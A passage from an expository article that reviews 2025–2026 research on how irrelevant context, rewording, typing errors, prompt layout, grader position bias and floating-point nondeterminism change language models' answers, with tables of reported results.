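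Suppose one relevant token scores 5 and every irrelevant token scores 0. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, the relevant token's weight is 148/(148 + 100), or 0.60, among 100 irrelevant tokens and 148/(148 + 10,000), or 0.015, among 10,000. Researchers call this drop in weight *dilution*. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the gap in scores must grow with the logarithm of the text's length to prevent dilution. Keeping a weight of 0.60 among 10,000 irrelevant tokens would require a gap of about 9.6 instead of 5.

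The example overstates dilution. If the irrelevant tokens' numbers vary at random, they partly cancel out in the average. The relevant token's contribution would then be about 15 times the combined contribution of the 100 irrelevant tokens, and about 1.5 times that of the 10,000. A real model also has many heads and layers, so one head can pick up a relevant token that another misses, and training can produce gaps much larger than 5.

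Designers can also change the attention formula. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the attention scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the context length. If the gap between the relevant token's score and the others' is 5 at 100 tokens, it becomes 10 at 10,000 tokens, and the relevant token's weight is 0.69 instead of 0.015. Other methods give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero.

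According to *FocuSFT* (2026), models also give extra attention weight to tokens at the beginning and end of the context, relevant or not, so they may overlook information in the middle. The first few tokens act as *attention sinks*, which absorb weight when no other token is strongly relevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that losing half the weight to a sink does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand, because the other half is spread across more tokens.

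However, dilution cannot fully explain errors in long contexts. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) cites an experiment by Du and colleagues in which long contexts lowered performance even when the models could attend only to the relevant tokens.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) invented 10,000 words from random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and strung them into ten meaningless contexts of 10,000 tokens each. They put each context before questions from four tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Eight models answered each question 20 times without the added text and twice after each of the ten contexts. The models answered without written reasoning,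 or with as little as their settings allowed.

For question *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the share of correct answers with the added text minus the share without it. The usual summary is the average of these changes over all *N* questions, but gains and losses can cancel out. Zhang and colleagues therefore report two other measures. *Instability* is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

(|*d*₁| + |*d*₂| + … + |*d*_N|) / *N*.

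*Worst-tail degradation* is the average fall in accuracy among the tenth of questions that suffered most.

Suppose a test has four questions. Irrelevant text raises accuracy by 0.4 on the first, lowers it by 0.4 on the second and leaves the other two unchanged. The mean change is zero, but the instability is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.2. Accuracy on the worst tenth of questions, rounded up to one question, falls by 0.4.

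Like the flip rate, both measures are above zero even if the text has no effect, because identical runs can give different answers. For a question that a model answers correctly half the time, chance alone produces an average difference of about 0.13 between two sets of 20 runs. Zhang and colleagues estimated this *noise floor* by repeatedly drawing both sets from the runs without added text, and subtracted it from their results. On GPQA, for example, GPT-5.5's instability was 9.5 points before the correction and 4.9 after.

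The table shows corrected results on GPQA for five of the eight models.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Mean change | Instability | Fall in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 points | 4.9 points | 12.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

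GPT-5.5's mean accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four tests, and its worst tenth fell by at most 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3's mean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points, but its worst tenth fell by about 50 points on three of the four tests. Oddly, 10,000 tokens of gibberish made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite considerably better at science questions.

The worst tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions, so the figure for Mistral is imprecise. To check whether the large falls were just an effect of selecting unlucky questions, Zhang and colleagues picked the worst questions using half the runs and measured the fall on the other half. The fall was 61.7 points for Mistral (95 per cent interval 40.0 to 74.8) and 15.6 points for GPT-5.5, so selection alone does not explain the large falls.

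The changes were also reproducible within each model. When the researchers randomly split a model's MMLU-Pro runs in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. Between different models, the average correlation was 0.00. If gibberish makes GPT-5.4 do worse on a question, Mistral is no more likely to do worse on that question than on any other, so testing one model does not show which questions are risky for another. Ambiguous wording did not predict the changes either. Questions that a model already answered inconsistently tended to change more, but the correlation was modest (0.21) and did not predict the direction of the change.

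In one example, GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9. With the added text, it calculated 22 / 2 as 11 but then wrote 11 + 9 = 19. Without the text, it also wrote 19 at first, but corrected itself when its explanation reached 20. Another question asked which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry and listed Z among the options. GPT-5.4 correctly chose E with the added text, but without it chose Z, which isn't a vowel.

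### Length and reasoning effort

Ten tokens of invented words were enough to change some answers noticeably, but they should have had almost no effect if dilution caused these changes. More text generally had a larger effect, up to a point that differed between models. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100.

Longer text also affected different questions than shorter text did. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A developer who tests a model with short distractors will therefore learn little about which questions it would get wrong after a long conversation.

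Written reasoning helped considerably. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both measures, though going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, but when Zhang and colleagues asked it to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the drop in its worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. High effort largely eliminated GPT-5.4's calculation errors, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

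Training a model to be more useful can make it less stable. On MMLU, an older general knowledge test, training to follow instructions raised Gemma 4 12B's accuracy from 58.5 to 78.5 per cent, but also raised its worst-tail degradation from 24.5 to 40.7 points. (The researchers measured this with 1,000 tokens of added text.)

### Documents, old chats and look-alikes

Real contexts contain sentences rather than gibberish. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called NoisyBench from 11 existing tests of retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They gave seven reasoning models 2,766 questions in four versions: alone, or preceded by random documents, random conversations between other people and a chatbot, or misleading passages that shared the question's theme but didn't help answer it. The retrieval tests already included such misleading passages, and Gemini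 2.5 Pro wrote them for the other tests. Most of the added texts were longer than 12,000 tokens.

The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on five of the tests. The last row is the ordinary average over all 11.

| Test | Question alone | Random documents | Random chat | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
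| Musique (combining facts from several documents) | 87.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 37.4% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 60.5% |
| TauBench (retail customer service with tools) | 74.8% | 70.4% | 40.0% | 25.2% |
| Average of all 11 tests | 80.2% | 74.2% | 67.3% | 57.0% |

Look-alike distractors lowered scores the most overall, though they hardly affected competition mathematics. Lee and colleagues write that random distractors caused the fall on the bias test from 94.0 to 60.5 per cent, and DeepSeek R1's fall from 93.0 to 33.7 per cent, but their table lists both results under look-alikes. Random documents and chats lowered DeepSeek R1's score only to 87.0 and 85.0 per cent. These bias results therefore fall well short of supporting the claim that random text alone makes models badly misaligned, although random text did lower scores.

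Lee and colleagues calculated the headline drop of "up to 80%" for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest score. With look-alikes, this model scored 0.8 per cent on the retail test, and that one result pulled its harmonic mean over 11 tests down to 6.3 per cent. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8 per cent, which is still a large drop, of 45 per cent.

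Tool use suffered especially badly, perhaps partly because of the scoring. TauBench gives credit for a task only if the model completes it in every one of several attempts. If a model's success rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent, its chance of succeeding in all four of four independent attempts falls from 66 to 41 per cent. This strict measure is reasonable for customer service, where every customer expects the right refund.

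In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the models tools such as document search and a calculator. The tools improved performance on clean questions, but with any of the three kinds of added text, the models did worse with tools than without them. The researchers suggest that models with tools accept whatever the tools return, carry mistaken guesses from one step into the next, and run searches based on the irrelevant text, which bring in more of it. These explanations are plausible, but comparing the scores doesn't separate them.

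### Why the studies disagree

Models look fragile in NoisyBench but steady in most of the averages in *The Illusion of Robustness*. This is partly because the studies tested different models. NoisyBench used models from 2025, while Zhang and colleagues included some from 2026. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the GPQA questions appear in both studies, and in the one by Rodionov and colleagues, which allows a closer comparison.

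| Study | Text before the GPQA question | gpt-oss-120b alone | With the text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Invented words, 10,000 tokens | 63.4% | 61.3% | −2.1 points |
| Lee and colleagues | Random documents | 78.2% | 75.3% | −2.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | Look-alikes | 78.2% | 73.2% | −5.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | Random chat | 78.2% | 65.9% | −12.3 |
| Rodionov and colleagues | Shakespeare's plays, 64,000 tokens | 78.3% | 57.6% | −20.7 |

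The first two rows nearly agree, so the studies are consistent on plainly irrelevant text of moderate length. Much of the difference in their overall results comes from NoisyBench's look-alikes and its harder tasks, which often require a model to choose between passages or act over many steps. Look-alikes are harder to discard than gibberish or the made-up names in the logic test. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the added text became more similar to the question. When they mixed several kinds of text without changing the total length, the models did worse than with any one kind, so length alone can't explain the losses.

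Look-alike passages are also less clearly irrelevant than gibberish. Lee and colleagues used a language model to check that each passage left the correct answer unchanged, and discarded 2.7 per cent of the samples. But a passage can pass this check and still look like evidence that a careful person would consider. Some of the errors may therefore reflect poor judgment about evidence rather than distraction in the strict sense.

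The drop in the table's last row is harder to explain. Shakespeare's plays are as irrelevant to a science question as random documents are, but the score fell seven times as far. The text was longer, and the model was also using much more reasoning than in the first row. It scored 63.4 per cent at the lowest effort, so reasoning had raised its score by about 15 points, and adding the plays removed that gain.

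### Reasoning that stops early

Rodionov and colleagues measured how much five reasoning models wrote before answering. They used GPQA and 400 mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with and without the Shakespeare text. The table gives the results on the mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
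|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models wrote less and made more mistakes. The largest reduction in reasoning length with the Shakespeare text was about 66 per cent, for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA. The 74 per cent in the abstract comes from a different condition, in which Gemini 3 Flash answered a science question after an unrelated exchange in the same chat. Its accuracy there fell by less than a percentage point, so shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy much. In a further test on 30 of the mathematics problems, two models lost most of their accuracy on the medium and hard ones.

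The models did not seem to confuse the play with the problem. In one geometry problem, Qwen3-32B wrote that Coriolanus becomes consul and goes into exile, "but this is unrelated to the geometry problem", and carried on. But it did less checking. On easier mathematics problems, it first stated a possible answer after an average of 698 tokens with Shakespeare and 797 without, a reduction of 12 per cent. The text after that first answer shrank by 36 per cent.

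Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the checks were shorter only because the model had happened to write more convincing solutions. They took nearly finished solutions, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue the same solution with different amounts of Shakespeare in front of the problem. The model finished within the next 64 tokens in 21 per cent of cases without added text and in 46 per cent with 16,000 added tokens. It also used "wait" and "alternatively" less often with the added text. The solutions were identical up to the cut, so the added text must have caused the difference. The model also reported higher confidence in the same partial solutions with the irrelevant text.

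This appears to conflict with NoisyBench, where look-alikes made models write more, and longer answers were less accurate. The difference is probably due to the kind of text. A look-alike gives a model something to examine, and Rodionov and colleagues chose Shakespeare because it doesn't. Lee and colleagues likewise found that output became slightly shorter as the added text became longer. NoisyBench's finding that longer answers were less accurate doesn't show that reasoning causes the errors, because a model may write more when it is already on the wrong track.

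Irrelevant text before a question doesn't always shorten a model's reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues found that invented words cut gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by a fifth at high effort, from 2,041 to 1,631 tokens, but slightly lengthened GPT-5.4's. Neither model's mean accuracy changed by more than half a point.

### Heads that let irrelevant text in

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the parts of a model through which irrelevant text harms its predictions. They studied small open models not yet trained to follow instructions. In one example, putting "Computers are useful." before the incomplete sentence "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1. On the scale these models use, that cuts the odds of "Berlin" by about two-thirds relative to any word whose score stayed the same.

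The model's internal representation of the word "Germany" hardly changed, so the information was still there. The researchers therefore ranked attention heads by a combination of how much weight they gave to the irrelevant text and how much less they contributed to the correct answer when that text was present. They call the top-ranked heads *intrusion heads*.

The output of such a head is the sum of a part from the added text and a part from everything else, mainly the question. The part from the added text raised the scores of words related to computers but did little to lower the score for "Berlin" directly. The heads contributed less to the score for "Berlin" mostly because the part from everything else became weaker. This fits dilution, since these heads moved some of their weight from the question to the added text. But only certain heads had this harmful effect, which one would not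 predict from the number of irrelevant tokens alone.

Kukreja and colleagues tested the idea by preventing about ten of these heads, roughly 1 per cent of the total, from giving any weight to the added text. Each head's weights must still sum to one, so the blocked weight moves to the rest of the text. If a head had given 40 per cent of its weight to the added text, every other weight grows by two-thirds (0.4/0.6). Blocking these heads recovered an average of 57 per cent of the lost accuracy on four tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine. The researchers had chosen the heads using simple factual sentences, so the gain did not come from tuning on those tests. Blocking 20 heads recovered only 31 per cent, probably because some of the extra heads also attend to useful context.

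This is good evidence that a few heads account for much of the interference in these models. It is unknown whether the same holds for much larger models or for models that reason at length. The explanation also covers only why answers get worse, but gibberish improved many answers in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Using the method as a remedy requires access to the model's internals and someone to mark which part of the prompt is context, and the method doesn't identify what is relevant.

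### Asking, tidying and training

Asking models for more effort helps little. Rodionov and colleagues told models to use the "absolute maximum" of reasoning and to check every assumption. With Shakespeare in the context, gpt-oss-120b then wrote 14 per cent more, but its accuracy fell from 64.0 to 61.8 per cent, while Gemma 4's rose from 67.0 to 70.9 per cent.

Asking a model to recheck its reasoning worked better when the irrelevant text was removed. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of Gemma's reasoning, accuracy rose to 68.3 per cent with the Shakespeare text still present and to 71.8 per cent without it, close to the original 72.7. But Qwen3.5 reached only 69.3 per cent without the text, well below its original 74.5, so removing the text did not fully repair reasoning that had begun with it present.

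Irrelevant text is also difficult to remove when nobody has labelled it. Lee and colleagues tried three automatic methods that rewrite the prompt or organise useful information into notes, but none helped much. The methods sometimes discarded information the task required, and they rely on language models, which the same distractors can mislead.

Lee and colleagues also compared a special prompt with three kinds of training. The table gives the mean of the 11 scores measured with look-alikes present.

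| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 26.8% | 50.3% |
| Prompt for finding information in long contexts | 35.5% | 33.2% | 50.9% |
| Training on example answers | 25.2% | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 40.8% | 39.7% | 50.8% |
| Reward for correct answers and for citing useful evidence | 42.9% | 42.4% | 52.7% |

Training on example answers badly harmed both Qwen models, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models losing abilities they already had. Prompting and example answers generally failed to help. The small Llama model was an exception, but it started from a very low score.

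The last row uses what Lee and colleagues call a rationale-aware reward. During training, the model has to include a marked passage in its reasoning that quotes or paraphrases the useful information from its context. A second model compares this passage with a reference and gives a reward if they match. If only correct answers were rewarded, a model would get the same reward for guessing or remembering the answer as for finding the evidence.

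Rewarding evidence gave all three models their best average, but only by 2 to 3 points over rewarding correct answers alone. Lee and colleagues report a much larger improvement for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5. However, the harmonic mean of the 11 scores they list is about 44.7, not 55.5, so the improvement was about 25 per cent rather than 55.

Rodionov and colleagues had similar partial success when they trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on ordinary problems mixed with problems that followed irrelevant text. Before the training, 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened the model's reasoning by 29 per cent and lowered its accuracy by 3.1 points. Afterwards, the same amount of Shakespeare shortened its reasoning by only 2 per cent but still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points.

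## The same question in a different form

Irrelevant differences in spelling, layout or tone can affect an answer, as added text can. Language models often answer the same question differently when it is written differently, and they sometimes give different answers even to identical prompts.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested this with patients' messages. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, whose case summaries GPT-4 had generated, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum for medical advice. They left out conditions that affect only one sex. They then made nine separate changes to each message:

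- swapping the patient's gender, or removing it;
- making the tone uncertain ("I think I've developed a rash") or colourful ("Oh god, I've developed a rash");
- adding typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or putting everything in capitals or lower case.

GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each message three times, with some randomness. A small language model recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or something similar. The advice could change even when the same message was sent again, so the researchers subtracted the rate of those changes from their results. The table gives the remaining effect on advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

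| Change to the message | Advice changed | Switched to managing at home | Switched wrongly, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

All nine changes to the message altered the advice significantly more often than resending it unchanged did. All except typing errors also shifted the advice significantly towards staying at home. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so some of the changes in advice must have been improvements, but those don't help a patient who should have seen a doctor and was told to stay at home.

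After most of the changes, the models told women not to see a clinician more often than they told men, including when the patient should have gone. When the message contained extra spaces, the models made about 7 per cent more errors for women than for men.

Some of these changes are partly relevant. "I think I've developed a rash" leaves some doubt about the rash, and a patient's sex can affect the likely cause of a symptom even when the condition occurs in both sexes. Lower-case letters and extra spaces are a cleaner test, and they also changed the advice. The models are old, though, and a small language model rewrote the tone and classified the answers. Doctors may react to tone as well. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models with physicians on such messages, cites research linking these ways of speaking to poorer care.

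### Layout, option order and position

Prompt layout once had a much larger effect. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) gave models 53 tasks in layouts that differed only in details such as spacing, punctuation, capital letters and the numbering of options. Across ten random layouts, the median gap between a model's best and worst accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. The most extreme difference was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

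Layout could change which model scored higher. If either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other had a 14 per cent chance of leading by at least 2 points in a different one. These models are now mainly of historical interest, and Sclar and colleagues' scoring method may have exaggerated the effect.

The order of answer options can also influence models' answers, and some models prefer particular options, according to earlier studies cited by Gourabathina and colleagues. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and picks option A for the rest. With the same knowledge, it scores 100 per cent if the correct answer is always A, 60 per cent if it is never A, and 70 per cent if correct answers are spread evenly over four options.

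A similar problem affects *model graders*, language models that developers use to assess other models' answers, often by choosing the better of two. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) summarises earlier research in which graders favoured whichever answer came first. In tests of 12 graders on more than 100,000 comparisons, each model's position preference was stable, and it mattered most when the two answers were close in quality. In an early version of the *JudgeSense* benchmark, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, the correct answer always came first, so a grader that always chose the first answer would have had a perfect score.

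A new benchmark tests whether rewording the instruction changes a grader's decision. For example, one version asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other "Is the following statement accurate?" Each grader judges each item twice with each wording, so that the researchers can account for random variation in its decisions.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks across 25 graders and 880 items, and on two tasks the loss was large enough to matter in practice, by a threshold the researchers had set. Agreement fell most when graders rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, about three times as much as on the next most affected task. Coherence still had the largest loss when the researchers reduced the scale to two values, which left fewer ways to disagree. Larger models within a family were not reliably more stable.

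*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a smaller test in which two graders chose between answers to ten questions, repeating each choice 20 times with each of two instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both instructions for eight questions, and the 2025 model GPT-4.1-mini did so for seven. The sample is very small, and the instructions were not quite equivalent because only the second told the grader to work step by step.

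### Typing errors in newer models

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer models on reading comprehension, common sense, story completion and school arithmetic. The study altered 10 per cent of the words in each prompt, either by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard ("expkains") or by swapping two neighbouring letters ("meltde"). A third version left the words intact but added fillers such as "um". The table gives average accuracy over the four tests.

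| Model | Original prompts | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.4 lost about as much accuracy as the much older GPT-4o, so the problem has not disappeared in newer models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the loss worse, since GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to neighbouring-key errors with reasoning and 9.3 without. But they tested the GPT models on only 100 questions per test, so a difference of about 5 points is weak evidence.

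The four open models tested hardly reacted to fillers. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5 per cent on the original arithmetic problems, 84.0 with fillers and 56.9 with swapped letters. Swapped letters probably do more harm because a model reads tokens, not letters. A filler adds familiar tokens and leaves the others unchanged, but a misspelling can break a familiar word into unusual fragments. These fragments carry less of the word's meaning and attract a disproportionate share of the model's attention weight.

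Some of the lost accuracy in arithmetic comes from typing errors that change the numbers in a problem. Swapping two characters can turn 48 into 84, and a model that then calculates correctly with 84 is still marked wrong. Among problems that the open models had originally solved, swapped characters led to a wrong answer 77 per cent of the time when they altered a number and 33 per cent of the time when they did not. Since a changed number is relevant to the problem, the arithmetic results overstate how much harmless typing errors matter. But altered numbers can't explain why GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 95 to 79 per cent on common-sense questions after neighbouring-key errors, since few of those questions depend on a number.

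### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the way researchers score answers. In one common method, the model doesn't write an answer. Software looks up the probability the model gives to each option, such as "A" or "B", and counts the most probable one as its choice. A model that would normally begin with "The answer is" may give all the bare letters a low probability, and a different layout can easily change which letter is most probable. Other methods search the written answer for an exact phrase and miss correct answers that are worded differently.

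Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. With the probability method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

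This is a serious problem for the older research. Sclar and colleagues mostly used the probability method, so scoring may account for much of the 76-point difference. Claims about a model's accuracy "under a different layout" also mean little without a description of the scoring.

But better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27 per cent of the questions, the answer was correct with some templates and wrong with others. For graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48 per cent. As with the pages of gibberish, a steady average can hide gains and losses on individual questions. Agreement across all 12 templates is a strict test, though. If each template independently had a 2.6 per cent chance of producing an odd result, about 27 per cent of questions would fail it.

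Rigid scoring also fails to explain the results for model graders. A grader answers with one of a few fixed labels, such as "YES" or "NO", so there are few correct answers in unexpected words for the software to miss. Hua and colleagues showed that replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the grader barely changed their results, but they did not test the effect of changing the grader's instruction, which Bellibatlu and colleagues measured.

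The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who took arithmetic problems containing an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in the part needed for the solution or in an equally long irrelevant part. Errors in the needed part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points (95 per cent interval 14.5 to 28.0), while those in the irrelevant part lowered it by 2.5 points (−1.2 to 6.2). If the scoring method had only been rejecting answers for their format, accuracy should have fallen by about the same amount in both cases. Altered numbers may again explain some of the 21-point drop, but the typing errors clearly affected the solutions themselves.

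*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a single, seemingly irrelevant word such as "and" can change the next word a model writes, although the same model often predicts that it won't.

### The identical prompt, sent twice

Developers can turn off the random choice of tokens by setting a model's *temperature* to zero, so that it always chooses the most probable one. Even then, identical prompts often produce different answers.

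Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025, traces the cause to rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of significant digits, in a format called *floating point*. When it adds a very large number to a very small one, it may have to drop the small one's digits. The order of the additions can therefore change the result. Take 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

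(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the exact value of 0.1 + 10²⁰ has 22 digits. The standard format keeps about 16, so it drops the 0.1 and stores 10²⁰. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the small one is added.

A language model performs many additions for every token, and their order depends on how busy the server is. To save time, the server processes requests from different users together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and combine the partial sums at the end. Splitting the sum changes the order in which the same numbers are added, and therefore how the intermediate results are rounded.

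Thinking Machines attributes the varying results to the number of other people's requests in the batch, which a user can neither see nor control. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines disputes this because the calculations a model needs to produce an answer generally give exactly the same result when the whole batch is the same.

Rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. The model then continues from different text, and the answers can diverge further.

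Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in 8.

Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. So the 80 versions don't mean the model reached 80 different conclusions. A task that requires a one-word decision would probably show much less variation. A decision is at risk of changing mainly when two options are nearly tied, or when an early difference in wording changes the reasoning that follows.

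The company fixed this by making the software add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix makes the software slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one, which is still about 60 per cent longer than with the ordinary software. The company says it had not put much effort into optimising it.

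### What is left of the claim about noise

Sunstein's claim that algorithms eliminate noise holds for a formula like the bail model, but not for language models as companies usually run them. Their noise comes from the random choice of tokens and from the effect of server load on rounding. Engineers can remove both, so whether to keep this kind of noise is a choice about cost and convenience.

A perfectly repeatable model's answers would still vary with the form of the question. Suppose a hospital runs such a model, and two patients with the same rash write to it, one calmly and one with "Oh god" at the start. One may get advice to see a doctor and the other to stay at home, and each will get the same advice every time. Because the two cases are the same, the system is still noisy in Sunstein's sense. The noise is also harder to detect, because resending the same message will never reveal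 it.

People vary in this way too, so a comparison between models and people depends on how much each varies. The experiments with patients' messages did not test doctors on the same altered messages, so they can't show whether a clinic would reduce this kind of noise by using a model.

### Averaging and its price

If irrelevant details of form push answers in different directions, averaging over several forms should cancel out much of the effect. This is easiest for graders that compare two answers. Suppose a grader chooses a particular answer 70 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent of the time when it comes second. If position shifts the result by the same amount in each order, the average of 60 per cent is the grader's preference without the effect of position. This method requires running each comparison twice. It also doesn't help when a grader judges only by position,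 because a grader that always chose the first answer would average 50 per cent for every pair.

Multiple-choice questions need more runs. Four options have 24 possible orders, although four orders are enough to put each option in each position once. Combining these four orders with ten layouts takes 40 runs per question. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of a model's scores over many layouts. To reduce the cost, they used a search method that uses most of its runs on layouts likely to give the highest or lowest score. It covered 320 layouts of GPT-3.5 prompts for less than $10 per task on average. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that researchers have to repeat such averaging for every new grader.

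When the scoring method causes the variation between layouts, better scoring can reduce it with much less work than averaging over more layouts. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of layouts. Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points under the probability method, so an average over 12 layouts would still have a standard error of about 8 points. Reducing that to half a point would take more than 3,000 layouts. Having another model read the written answers brought the standard deviation itself down to half a point.

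Averaging is harder to apply to a patient's message, because the patient sends only one version. Software would have to produce the others, and rewriting can introduce new errors. Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of repairing misspelled questions before a small Llama model answered them. When the errors came from hitting neighbouring keys, a spelling checker recovered 30 per cent of the lost accuracy in reading comprehension, but when letters were swapped, it made arithmetic worse. When the model was asked to correct the text itself, its accuracy in reading comprehension fell from 73 to 13 per cent, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Restoring the original tokens fully recovered the lost accuracy, but that requires the correctly typed message, which a hospital would not have.

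## Psychological tests of attention and bias given to language models

Many of the experiments on language models had no human comparison, so they can't show whether people would have done better. Psychologists have tested people's attention and biases for decades, and researchers now give language models the same tests.

### Forty coloured words

In the Stroop task, which dates from the 1930s, people see colour names printed in ink that may not match and have to name the ink's colour. If BLUE is printed in red, the right answer is "red". The word is an irrelevant input, but people read so automatically that a conflicting word slows them down and causes some mistakes.

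Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pictures of word lists and asked them to read the words or name the colours. PNAS Nexus published the study in June 2026, and the press reported that the models had collapsed.

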